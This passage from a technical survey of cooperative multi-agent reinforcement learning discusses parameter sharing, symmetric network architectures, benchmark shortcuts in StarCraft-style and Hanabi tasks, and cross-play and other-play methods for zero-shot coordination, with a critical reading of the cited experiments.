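Without parameter sharing, agent $i$ has its own weights $\theta_i$ and follows the policy $\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid o_i)$. With sharing, all agents use the same weights $\theta$ and follow $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$. They can still act differently because each receives its own observation. A common variant, $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i, i)$, adds the agent's identity as an input. The identity is usually encoded as a one-hot code, a list of $n$ numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in position $i$.

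Sharing saves data because every agent's experience trains the same weights. A 60-step battle with five Marines gives a shared network 300 examples, compared with 60 for each of five separate networks. The real gain is less than fivefold because the Marines see much the same battle. *Phantom* (2022) measured the effect of sharing in a simulated advertising market with 60 learning agents in three families of 20, though this is not a team task. Training converged in about 8 minutes with shared policies and about 22 minutes without them, and sharing cut memory use by a factor of almost 3.5.

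### Invariance and equivariance

Sharing a policy uses the symmetry for one agent at a time. A network that takes the whole team as input, such as a central critic, can use it too.

Let $x_i$ describe agent $i$, and let $\sigma$ be any reordering of the agents. A function $f$ is permutation invariant if reordering the agents leaves its output unchanged:

$$f(x_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, x_{\sigma(n)}) = f(x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

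This suits a critic, which outputs one value for the team. A function $g$ with one output per agent is permutation equivariant if the outputs move along with the agents:

$$g_i(x_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, x_{\sigma(n)}) = g_{\sigma(i)}(x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

This suits policies, because an agent's action should depend on its situation and not on its place in the list. If the function also takes actions as input, $x_i$ must contain both agent $i$'s observation and its action, so that reordering the agents keeps the two paired.

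Suppose three agents can each be in one of ten situations. An ordinary critic has to learn values for $10^3 = 1{,}000$ ordered lists of situations. An invariant critic's output depends only on how many agents are in each situation, which leaves 220 cases. With ten agents, invariance reduces the number of cases from ten billion to 92,378.

Equivariance also reduces the number of weights. A general linear layer that takes one number from each of three agents and returns one number to each has nine weights. An equivariant one has two, a weight $a$ for the agent itself and a weight $b$ for everyone else:

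$$y_i = a\,x_i + b \sum_{j \neq i} x_j.$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the inputs (1, 2, 5) give the outputs (9, 10, 13). If the first and last agents are swapped, the inputs (5, 2, 1) give (13, 10, 9). For 100 agents, the general layer has 10,000 weights, but the equivariant layer still has two, so the same layer works for a team of any size.

### How attention and graph networks keep the symmetry

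The linear layer treats all teammates alike, but a nearby teammate may matter more than a distant one. Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind modern language models, computes how much each teammate should count. From each agent's input, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query $q_i$, the key $k_i$ and the value $v_i$. The output for agent $i$ is a weighted average of all the agents' values:

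$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. Teammates whose keys match the agent's query count for more. Reordering the agents only reorders the terms of the sum, so the layer is equivariant.

Akman and Kucharski (2026), in *PC3D*, use attention to produce both invariant and equivariant outputs. Their critic has a small, fixed number of learned queries that belong to no agent. Each query produces a weighted average over the whole team, so these summaries are invariant, and the critic estimates the team's value from them. Each agent's encoding then attends to the summaries to get its own context, and these contexts are equivariant.

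Graph networks suit teams with a known pattern of interaction. The designer draws a link between agents that affect each other, and each agent updates its description $h_i$ with a sum over its set of neighbours $N(i)$:

$$h_i' = \phi\Big(h_i, \sum_{j \in N(i)} \psi(h_j)\Big).$$

All agents use the same functions $\phi$ and $\psi$, and the order of the neighbours doesn't affect the sum. One round gives each agent information from its direct neighbours, and a second round adds information from their neighbours. Attention across the whole team amounts to a graph that links every agent to every other, with the network computing the strength of each link.

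Some theory exists for known patterns of interaction. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems* (2020) covers agents that each interact with a random subset of the others. It relies on a decay property, under which an agent can estimate its value function from its neighbourhood alone, and proves that an actor-critic algorithm learns a nearly optimal local policy. But the algorithm stores values in tables, whose size still grows exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood. The paper leaves open whether similar guarantees hold when a neural network or other function approximator replaces the tables.

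### When identical agents must act differently

An equivariant network must give two agents with the same input the same output. This is a problem if the agents should divide the work.

Kuba and colleagues show how bad the problem can get with a game in which an even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1 once, without observing anything. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and 0 otherwise. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time.

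Now suppose that all agents share one policy, which plays 0 with probability $p$. Each of the two winning joint actions needs $n/2$ zeros and $n/2$ ones, so the expected reward is

$$J(p) = 2\,p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2} = 2\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{n/2}.$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = \tfrac12$, where it equals $\tfrac14$. The best that a shared policy can do is therefore

$$J_{\text{shared}} = 2 \cdot \big(\tfrac14\big)^{n/2} = \frac{2}{2^n}.$$

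That is 50% of the optimum for two agents, about 3% for six, and about 0.0002% for twenty. A shared policy that always plays the same action earns no reward.

With identity inputs, all agents can share the policy "play 0 if $i \le n/2$, otherwise play 1", which earns 1 every time.

The game is not fully symmetric, since it matters which agents form each half. With four agents, (0,0,1,1) earns 1 but (0,1,0,1) earns nothing. Symmetric networks also fail on fully symmetric tasks, such as the permutation game from the previous section, in which $n$ interchangeable agents must pick $n$ different numbers. A shared policy without identities does best by picking at random, and succeeds with probability $n!/n^n$, which is 1.5% for six agents. If six agents instead choose between two actions and any even split counts as success, 20 of the 64 joint actions succeed, so a shared random policy succeeds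 31% of the time. The loss depends mostly on how exact the division of labour must be.

In most tasks, agents also differ in what they observe. A shared policy can then learn a rule such as "whoever is closer to the bridge crosses first", which determines who goes first without any identity input, unless both agents are equally close.

### Choosing actions one agent at a time

Agents can also divide the work by choosing in turn, like the auto-regressive policies in the previous section. Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, built this idea into the multi-agent transformer, which treats the team as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence:

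1. An encoder applies attention across all agents' observations. It outputs an encoding of each agent's situation and an estimate of its value.
2. A decoder chooses the first agent's action from these encodings.
3. The decoder chooses the next agent's action with the first action as an additional input, and continues in this way until every agent has one.

During training, the actions are already recorded, so the decoder can process all agents in parallel, with a mask that keeps it from using the actions of later agents. This makes training faster than with HAPPO's one-by-one updates, especially for large teams.

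For ten agents with five actions each, the decoder compares only 50 options. Wen and colleagues justify this method with the advantage decomposition from the previous section, and conclude that the team's return never falls during training. However, the transformer trains with clipped updates like those of PPO, so the practical algorithm, like HAPPO, only approximates the procedure to which the guarantee applies.

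Choosing in sequence could also help with relative overgeneralisation. In the Penalty Game, A looks bad to the first agent as long as the second acts at random. But the second agent can learn separate responses to A and to B. If the first agent keeps trying A until the second has learned to answer it with A, playing A will earn the first agent 2, while playing B earns 1.

Wen and colleagues report better results than MAPPO and HAPPO on StarCraft, simulated robots, robotic hands and football. But the comparison is not quite even, because the transformer's agents have to share their observations and actions with each other at every step. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that this makes execution centralised, although researchers often describe the method as centralised training with decentralised execution. Wen and colleagues also tested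 a version called MAT-Dec, which keeps the encoder as a central critic but gives each agent a policy that uses only its own observation.

Attention also becomes expensive in large teams. It compares every agent with every other, so a team of 1,000 needs a million comparisons per layer. Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Performant, Memory Efficient and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a cheaper operation called retention. The final version of their paper appeared as *Sable* (2025), after the name of the system. In Sable's decoder, each agent adds its contribution to a running summary $h$ of fixed size, and its output depends on the summary so far:

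$$h_i = h_{i-1} + k_i^{\top} v_i, \qquad y_i = q_i h_i.$$

The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents. Between time steps, Sable multiplies the summary by a number between 0 and 1, so that older information fades, and it clears the summary at the end of each episode. Nothing fades within a time step, because an agent's place in the list should not affect how much it counts. For the same reason, training shuffles the agents' order.

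Mahjoub and colleagues tested Sable on 45 tasks in six environments, with ten training runs per task, and it had the best result on 34. In a small warehouse with four robots, it scored 32.8, compared with 25.7 for the multi-agent transformer, 17.4 for MAPPO and 10.5 for IPPO. With 512 agents, it processed up to 6.5 times as many steps per second as the transformer, and it could handle more than 1,000 agents.

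These scores don't isolate the benefit of symmetry. Unlike the multi-agent transformer, Sable uses earlier observations, which may account for much of the gap on tasks where agents see little. Both models also pool information from all agents while acting, which MAPPO and IPPO cannot do. For the largest teams, Mahjoub and colleagues save memory by processing agents in groups, so Sable's encoder can no longer relate every agent to every other.

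*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) tries a different replacement for attention. *Oryx* (2025) adapts Sable to learning from fixed data and reports the best results so far on more than 80% of 65 datasets.

### Interference between agents that share weights

A shared network with identity inputs can represent any division of roles, but training may not find it. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two games in which agents see everyone's previous actions. The Specialisation Game rewards agents for choosing different actions, and the Synchronisation Game rewards them for choosing the same one. The table shows average rewards over ten training runs with a simple policy-gradient method.

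| Game and team size | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation, 2 agents | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Specialisation, 4 agents | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Specialisation, 16 agents | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Synchronisation, 2 agents | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Synchronisation, 4 agents | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Synchronisation, 16 agents | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

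The Synchronisation Game gives the strongest support for building in symmetry. A shared network solves it at every team size, while agents with separate networks almost never agree once there are 16 of them. In the Specialisation Game, separate networks do better than a shared one, and adding each agent's identity to the shared network's input closes only a small part of the gap.

Even the separate networks may not have learned much in the largest team. The shared network's rewards are almost exactly $1/n$, which is what a team would earn if every agent chose the same action and the reward were the fraction of actions that are distinct. If the reward works this way, 16 agents choosing at random would also earn about 0.64.

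Tessera and colleagues attribute the poor results with identity inputs to conflicting gradients. Suppose two agents see the same thing, but one should play A and the other B. The first agent's experience changes the shared weights to make A more likely after this observation, and the second agent's experience pushes the same weights the other way. Tessera and colleagues measured the agents' updates and found that they did tend to point in opposing directions. When they removed the observations and left only the identities as input, the updates became nearly independent and the team received more reward at every team size. This works here because the agents can specialise without their observations, but in most tasks they need them.

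HyperMARL keeps both inputs but separates their roles. A hypernetwork $h_\psi$ takes only the agent's identity, or a learned code $e^i$ for it, and outputs the weights of that agent's policy, $\theta^i = h_\psi(e^i)$. The policy then takes only the observation. The update for the hypernetwork's weights $\psi$ becomes

$$\nabla_\psi J = \sum_i \underbrace{\nabla_\psi h_\psi(e^i)}_{\text{depends on identity}} \;\underbrace{Z_i}_{\text{agent } i\text{'s average policy gradient}}.$$

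Each agent's noisy experience is thus averaged into $Z_i$ before it affects the weights that all agents share.

Tessera and colleagues tested HyperMARL on 22 scenarios with two to 30 agents. In Dispersion, where four agents must take different roles, ordinary shared networks performed poorly, while HyperMARL did as well as separate networks. It also matched methods with separate policies on a simulated humanoid whose 17 joints are separate agents. When the researchers mixed the two inputs again by also feeding the observation into the hypernetwork, performance fell on both tasks. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the rest of the design stayed the same. The main drawback is that a hypernetwork has many more weights than the policies it produces.

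On SMAX, the StarCraft-like benchmark, HyperMARL and ordinary shared networks reached similar final results. Tessera and colleagues class these battles as tasks where all agents should behave alike. If they are right, the field's favourite benchmark particularly suits shared networks, and good results there are weak evidence about teams that need specialists.

Selective parameter sharing is a compromise between one network for all agents and a separate network for each. As Tessera and colleagues describe it, the method groups agents into clusters based on their initial experience, then trains one network per cluster. The designer has to choose the number of clusters in advance. HyperMARL, which doesn't require this choice, did at least as well in their comparison.

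Kuba and colleagues also tested policy sharing on simulated robots. When HATRPO's agents shared one policy, training was noisier and ended at a worse result, and sharing hurt more with six agents than with two. HATRPO with sharing still beat MAPPO, and HATRPO also beat MAPPO and IPPO when all three used separate policies. Whether agents share a policy therefore explains only part of HATRPO's lead on these robots.

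### Exploration under one shared policy

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) describes what seems to be a more basic failure. Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, all controlled by one Q-network. At every step, each agent cooperates or defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. If only one cooperates, it loses $D$ and the defector earns $1 + D$, where $D$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. The network's input is five bits, which encode the last actions of the agent and its neighbours. The agents trained for 95,000 steps, exploring less and less, and Weng and Lee then measured how often they cooperated over another 5,000 steps. They repeated each setting with 30 random seeds.

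Cooperation fell steadily as Weng and Lee increased either $D$ or the amount of early exploration. The network's values for cooperating and defecting moved closer together until they were nearly equal, though training did not diverge. Weng and Lee blame the shared network, which they say cannot accommodate conflicting signals from so many agents.

Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In one test, they divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. They report that cooperation withstood more exploration with ten networks than with one. But they counted cooperation as collapsed below 55% with one network and below 15% with ten, because the agents with ten networks cooperated much less to begin with. So the test does not show that splitting the network makes agents more cooperative.

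Lack of capacity is also an unlikely cause. Five bits can take only 32 values, and a network with 96 hidden units can store any pair of action values for each of them. Missing information is a more plausible cause. When Weng and Lee added the current exploration level and the progress of training to the input, cooperation stayed stable as exploration increased.

More importantly, this is not a team task. Each agent is rewarded for its own games and gets more reward by defecting, whatever its neighbours do. If each pair shared its total reward instead, that total would be 2 for two cooperators, $(1 + D) - D = 1$ for one cooperator and one defector, and 0 for two defectors. The total equals the number of cooperators, so a sum of individual values can represent it exactly, and cooperating would always be the better choice. The study is a reason to be careful with exploration when many agents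 share a network, but the collapse it describes need not occur in teams with a shared reward.

### Teams that change size

Symmetric networks should have a clear advantage when the number of agents changes. A critic with a fixed slot for each agent cannot accept an additional one, while attention and graph layers accept any number.

Building in the symmetry works very well in the easiest cases. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) trains one policy for each of two types of building, in 27 minutes total, and uses the same two policies for 7 to 1,000 agents. But the method assumes separable dynamics, meaning one agent's actions do not change how another agent's state develops. The agents coordinate through a common number that works roughly like a price. The paper also argues that methods with central critics must retrain whenever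 the team changes size, which is true of critics with fixed slots but not of invariant ones.

Agents that get in each other's way are a harder test. Akman and Kucharski trained agents in teams of varying size, then tested them in larger teams without further training. In Simple Spread and a warehouse task, they trained with up to eight agents and tested with nine and ten. In a foraging game, where agents must join forces to collect food, they trained with up to six and tested with seven and eight. The table shows average returns over five training runs, with the foraging scores multiplied by 100. Higher returns are better.

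| Method | Simple Spread | Foraging | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | −103.4 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| MAPPO, critic with fixed slots | −86.1 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| MAPPO, invariant critic | −84.4 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| PC3D without distillation | −80.7 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| PC3D | −79.2 | 9.0 | 7.7 |

An invariant critic improved MAPPO on all three tasks, but only slightly on Simple Spread, and in the warehouse it did no better than IPPO, which has no central critic. This is not surprising, since the critic is used only during training, and the policies themselves must infer the number of teammates and adapt to it.

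PC3D therefore also changes the policies. Each agent uses its own history to estimate the context that the critic would have given it, and adjusts its decisions based on that estimate. Distillation trains these estimates to match the critic's contexts. On two of the tasks, the new critic and policy network accounted for nearly all of the gain without distillation. Distillation seems to matter more in the warehouse, but the results there varied so much between runs (with standard deviations of up to 3) that five runs are too few to tell. The comparison also doesn't show how much better a team would do if it had trained with ten agents from the start, and ten is only two more than the number used in training.

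Identity inputs make it harder to change a team's size. If a team has trained with eight agents, a ninth needs an identity code that the network has never seen. Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026), in *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study teams whose members can create new agents during a task, for example to have enough predators to surround a prey. Their agents share parameters and observe their own identities, so the designer fixes a maximum team size in advance, and each new agent takes the lowest unused number. This keeps the network's input the same length, but the team can't grow beyond that maximum. A team that needs specialists and has no fixed limit on its size would have to assign roles by what the agents can do or see, instead of by number.

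## The view that the test tasks are easier than they look

The four explanations so far attribute a team's high scores to some part of the learning system, but the scores may also be high partly because the tasks are easy. In a general Dec-POMDP, agents need memory to work out what they cannot see and to predict their teammates, but a particular task may require much less. If agents can win without memory, or even without using their observations, their scores are poor evidence that they can coordinate under uncertainty, whichever network and algorithm produced them.

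### Winning StarCraft battles without looking

On each first-version StarCraft map, every battle starts with the same units in the same places. If nothing in a task is random, the agents can play optimally by each following a fixed list of actions, without observing anything.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested how close the maps come to this. They trained open-loop policies, whose only inputs were the agent's identity and the current time step, and compared them with ordinary policies that also received the usual observations, including those of allies and enemies. The learning algorithm could still use the full state while training the open-loop policies.

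Open-loop teams trained with MAPPO did as well as ordinary ones on several easier maps, including one with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side. They did clearly worse with eight Marines against nine and with 27 against 30, but their win rates were still high. QMIX, unlike MAPPO, also learned to play two Colossi against 64 Zerglings open-loop. Open-loop training failed completely on only four maps: five Marines against six, six Hydralisks against eight Zealots, six Zealots against 24 Zerglings, and eight mixed units against nine.

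These four maps include some that showed the largest differences between algorithms in earlier sections, such as the battle of six against 24 that QMIX used to lose and newer systems nearly always win. Memorised routines are therefore unlikely to explain those gains, though failing to learn an open-loop solution does not prove that none exists. The finding casts more doubt on comparisons on the easier maps, where a method may rank highly because it memorises a routine quickly.

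Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict the team values of trained QMIX networks from the time step alone. The typical error was below 12% of the average value on every map they tested except five Marines against six, where even a predictor with all the information was off by 14%. This is weaker evidence than the open-loop wins, because a team's value depends heavily on how much of the battle is left, while the choice between two actions may depend on a difference in value of only 1% or 2%.

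The redesigned test, SMACv2, randomises the battles and gives each type of unit its own sight and attack range. In the original, all units had the same ranges. An open-loop version of MAPPO failed on every new map, including those on which QMIX and MAPPO often won.

Randomness forces agents to use their observations, but they need to rely on each other only when one agent sees something that matters to a teammate's choice and that the teammate can neither see nor work out. Ellis and colleagues call this meaningful partial observability. It is rare in the original battles because units see farther than they shoot, so an agent usually sees every enemy it could attack.

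They therefore added a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to keep seeing it. Each teammate can also see that enemy with probability $p$. This version also stops marking which attacks are possible, since agents could use those marks to find hidden enemies. With six agents against five enemies and $p = 1$, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some maps. With $p = 0$ they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and $p = 0.5$ was about as hard. Both methods thus did much worse when agents had to convey what they saw through their actions than when they all saw the same enemies.

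### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in 37 scenarios from several test suites. They trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with recurrent networks and with feed-forward networks, which have no memory of past observations. They ran each combination ten times, without sharing parameters between agents. In the five original Overcooked layouts they used only IPPO, because both cooks see the whole room and a central critic would get no extra information.

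The audit compares returns with and without memory, and also examines what the agents' actions depend on. For the latter it uses conditional mutual information, written $I(X; Y \mid Z)$. This is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces one's uncertainty about $Y$ when one already knows $Z$. The main probes are:

- Benefit from memory: whether recurrent teams earn reliably more than memoryless ones, according to a statistical test on paired training runs.
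- Use of history: how much an agent's history reveals about its action beyond its current observation, $I(H_t^i; A_t^i \mid O_t^i)$.
- Private information: how much a teammate's history and current observation reveal about an agent's action beyond what the agent's own history and observation do.
- Same-moment coupling: how much two agents' simultaneous actions reveal about each other beyond what both currently observe. Agents that always head for different landmarks would show this.
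- Influence over time: how much a teammate's past reveals about an agent's next action beyond the agent's own past, averaged over the episode.

Estimates of mutual information are often above zero even for unrelated quantities. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within every episode, recomputed the probes, and counted a property as present only if its real value exceeded the average value from the shuffled data.

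In the particle environment Speaker-Listener, a speaker that cannot move sees the goal and sends short messages to a listener that cannot see it. The probes measured more influence over time here than in the other two particle tasks. In Simple Spread, where agents cannot send messages, history and private information mattered most.

The table shows how many scenarios each property appeared in. In MABrax, the body parts of simulated robots are separate agents. OvercookedV2 is a redesign of Overcooked that hides some information from the cooks.

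| Suite | Scenarios | Memory raised returns | Private information | Same-moment coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, randomised maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MABrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
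| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Agents' use of history exceeded the shuffled baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised returns in only 16 (43%). Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents often track past information that gives them no advantage, and that success on popular benchmarks often doesn't require the reasoning that makes Dec-POMDPs hard. Actions can also depend only slightly on history. In Simple Reference, another particle task, history accounted for only about 6% of the uncertainty about an agent's action that remained once the current observation was known.

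The counts for the other three properties are probably too high. Beating the average of the shuffled values is a weak test, because pure noise would pass it about half the time. A property also counts as present if any agent shows it under any of the training setups. The audit therefore requires less evidence to declare a property present than to declare it absent. In the original Overcooked, for example, the cooks have no private information about the room, but the probe still detected some in one of the five layouts.

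The probes measure statistical dependence, which does not necessarily mean that one agent influences another, since both may be reacting to the same earlier event. They also describe only what these algorithms learned, and a better algorithm might use information that these policies ignored.

### How much the memory result depends on the choice of tasks

The 43% is an average over very different suites. Memory helped in all 12 StarCraft-style scenarios and all three particle scenarios, but in none of the 16 Overcooked layouts. The share rises to 16 of 32 without the five fully observable layouts, and to 16 of 21, or 76%, without any Overcooked layouts. A researcher who works mainly on StarCraft could reasonably conclude from the same data that memory nearly always helps.

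The StarCraft-style result is also ambiguous, because nine of the 12 scenarios are versions of the original maps, where a recurrent network could use its memory simply to count time steps. Ellis and colleagues found that knowing the time step is enough to play many of those maps well. However, memory also raised returns on the three randomised maps, where counting is much less useful.

A lack of benefit from memory is also hard to interpret. A recurrent network can represent any policy that a comparable memoryless network can, because it can learn to ignore its memory. Yet the recurrent teams typically scored lower in 12 of the 16 Overcooked layouts, by 220 points in the worst case, and on two of the five robots. Recurrent networks were probably harder to train on these tasks, which could hide a real benefit from memory.

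Hanabi is the most puzzling case because players learn about their own cards from hints spread over many turns, so memory should be valuable. But the recurrent teams scored only 0.28 points more than the memoryless ones, which was not a significant difference. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, an earlier paper by the same group, also found nearly identical scores and concluded that the game does not adequately test memory-based reasoning. It also mentions that its agents could see the entire discard pile, so they had less to remember.

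The other possibility is that the learners were too weak to benefit from memory. Tessera and colleagues write that IPPO and MAPPO failed to make meaningful use of recurrent networks in Hanabi. Both studies used an entropy coefficient of 0.01, which controls how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that recurrent IPPO agents trained on Hanabi with a coefficient of 0.05 could play almost perfectly with agents from other training runs. They did not test whether memory was responsible, but their result shows that what IPPO learns in Hanabi depends heavily on this setting, so a comparison at 0.01 cannot settle whether the game requires memory.

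Memory made a large difference in Yokai, a newer cooperative game that some researchers use in place of Hanabi. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO agents on Yokai in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, and agents with either of two kinds of recurrent network did substantially better than those with feed-forward networks.

### Coordinating without observations or memory

*Remembering the Markov Property* also shows experimentally how a team can avoid the intended problem altogether. In its Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action at every step and try to predict what the others will choose. They share a reward that depends on how accurate the predictions are. Each agent sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours. The game seems to require agents to model their teammates, since a team can score well only if its members predict one another.

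IPPO agents with recurrent networks scored 9.97 and memoryless ones 9.59, both close to the best possible. The researchers then trained "blind" agents, which received no observations, not even their own past actions. These scored 8.94 with recurrent networks and 9.23 without. The blind agents had settled on fixed patterns of action, and each learned what to expect from the others through the reward alone. Even the agents that received observations made little use of them.

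Such an arrangement is an arbitrary convention that works among agents trained together. To test how fragile it was, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with scripted ones. Scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8 for every type of agent. The agents with observations did no better overall than the blind ones, although they could see what some of their new partners were doing.

The same networks learned to watch their partners when the task required it. The researchers trained new agents alongside two scripted partners, each of which repeats an action a fixed number of times before moving to the next, for example 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3. Each episode starts at a random point in a partner's cycle, so the learning agents cannot know its first action in advance. An agent that knows only the partner's last action can guess that it will repeat and be right two times in three, whereas an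 agent that counts the repeats can also predict the changes. Recurrent networks learned to predict these partners well, memoryless ones did worse, and blind ones failed. The researchers therefore attribute agents' reliance on conventions to the design of tasks, not the capacity of the networks.

The experiment proves that conventions can replace inference, but the Prediction Game makes this unusually easy. It has no hidden state apart from the agents' choices, and any predictable pattern is as good as any other. In Hanabi, by contrast, a good move depends on the cards, and the mutual information between observations and actions reached 69% of its maximum, compared with 22% on randomised SMAX maps. The robots in MABrax are closer to the Prediction Game. On some of them, blind agents without a clock earned a substantial part of the usual return.

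### Cross-play and other-play

Researchers can detect conventions by training several teams separately and then exchanging their members. Self-play measures how well agents do with the partners they trained with, and cross-play how well they do with agents from other teams. For two-player teams $\pi$ and $\rho$, the cross-play score is

$$XP(\pi, \rho) = \tfrac12\big(J(\pi^1, \rho^2) + J(\rho^1, \pi^2)\big),$$

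where $J(\pi^1, \rho^2)$ is the expected return when the first player comes from $\pi$ and the second from $\rho$. A large gap between the two scores indicates that the teams rely on incompatible conventions.

The Penalty Game from the first section shows how this happens. One team may learn to play A and another to play C, and both earn 2 in self-play. If they exchange members, one player chooses A and the other C, and the team scores −2. Across many teams equally likely to have learned either convention, the average cross-play score is 0. Teams that settled on B would earn 1 with any partner who did the same. B is therefore the best choice when playing with strangers, even though it is the mistake that relative overgeneralisation causes in a fixed team.

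Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turned this reasoning into a training method. A symmetry $\phi$ of a task is a relabelling that leaves the task unchanged, such as swapping A and C in the Penalty Game. Other-play applies a random symmetry to the partner's policy during training and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

If both agents in the Penalty Game prefer A, the relabelled partner plays C half the time, so they earn 0 on average. If both prefer B, relabelling changes nothing and they earn 1, so other-play selects B. In Hu, Lerer and colleagues' example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so strangers have a one-in-nine chance of matching, whereas other-play chooses the tenth.

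Hanabi's symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging its five colours. Without other-play, agents can learn private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play its leftmost card. Hu, Lerer and colleagues studied one pair in which an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took this to mean "play your second card".

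They trained 12 agents with each of four methods. SAD is a strong Q-learning method for Hanabi. In the auxiliary task, agents predict whether each of their own cards is playable. The table gives average scores out of 25.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

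The self-play scores did not show which agents would cooperate with strangers. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with the best other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, than with a leading self-play agent, averaging 9.15. Different people played the same deals with each agent, and the other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 deals and tied on two.

Other-play only removes conventions that break a known symmetry. It does not remove a code in which every colour hint means "play your fifth card", because that code treats all colours alike. The worst of the other-play partners in Hanabi used this code. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), other-play agents tend to hint a playable card's rank, and their partners often play it without knowing its colour. This is also a convention, but one that many training runs arrive at.

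Forkel and colleagues found that agents can sometimes become compatible even when the designer doesn't specify any symmetries. They proved that with a high enough entropy coefficient, exact policy-gradient training leads to the same joint policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects all of the task's symmetries. The proof assumes a policy stored as a table, with a separate entry for each action in each history, not a neural network. The entropy coefficient sets the strength of a reward for randomness, which on its own is highest only when agents choose uniformly. If this reward is strong enough, it removes the separate peaks that correspond to different conventions. After training, each agent can always take its most likely action.

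This recipe gave IPPO better cross-play in Hanabi than all previous specialised methods. But in Yokai, a coefficient high enough to make all training runs agree produced agents that played extremely poorly, even after they stopped acting randomly.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that Hanabi agents trained with a risk-averse variant of PPO lost less performance when paired with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with IPPO. Researchers also use similar games to test language models. One game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) has the structure of the Penalty Game, with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback.

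### How architecture affects cross-play

The design of the network may affect how compatible agents are, but the evidence is thin because Hu, Lerer and colleagues ran only three training runs per design. They varied the number of layers and whether a connection bypassed the recurrent part. With other-play, agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another, and cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complex. One possible explanation is that larger networks have more ways to form a private code.

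Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built colour symmetry into the network itself. This is the same idea as the equivariant layers of the previous section, applied to the colours of cards instead of the order of agents. For a set $G$ of rearrangements, they replace a network $\psi$ with

$$S(\psi)(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\,\psi(L_g x).$$

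The new network recolours the observation $x$ in each way that $G$ allows, runs the original network on each version, translates the outputs back to the original colours and averages them, so no colour can have a special meaning.

Agents that trained with ten rearrangements and used this average in play scored 16.08 in cross-play, compared with 15.32 for other-play agents that trained with all 120. The difference is about one standard error, so it may be due to chance. The method can also modify trained agents without retraining them. It raised cross-play from 10.53 to 13.62 for independent Q-learners and from 15.32 to 16.48 for other-play agents, but only from 2.52 to 3.61 for SAD. The gain for SAD is much smaller than the gain from training it with other-play. Averaging over colours does not make agents agree once they have learned very different conventions.

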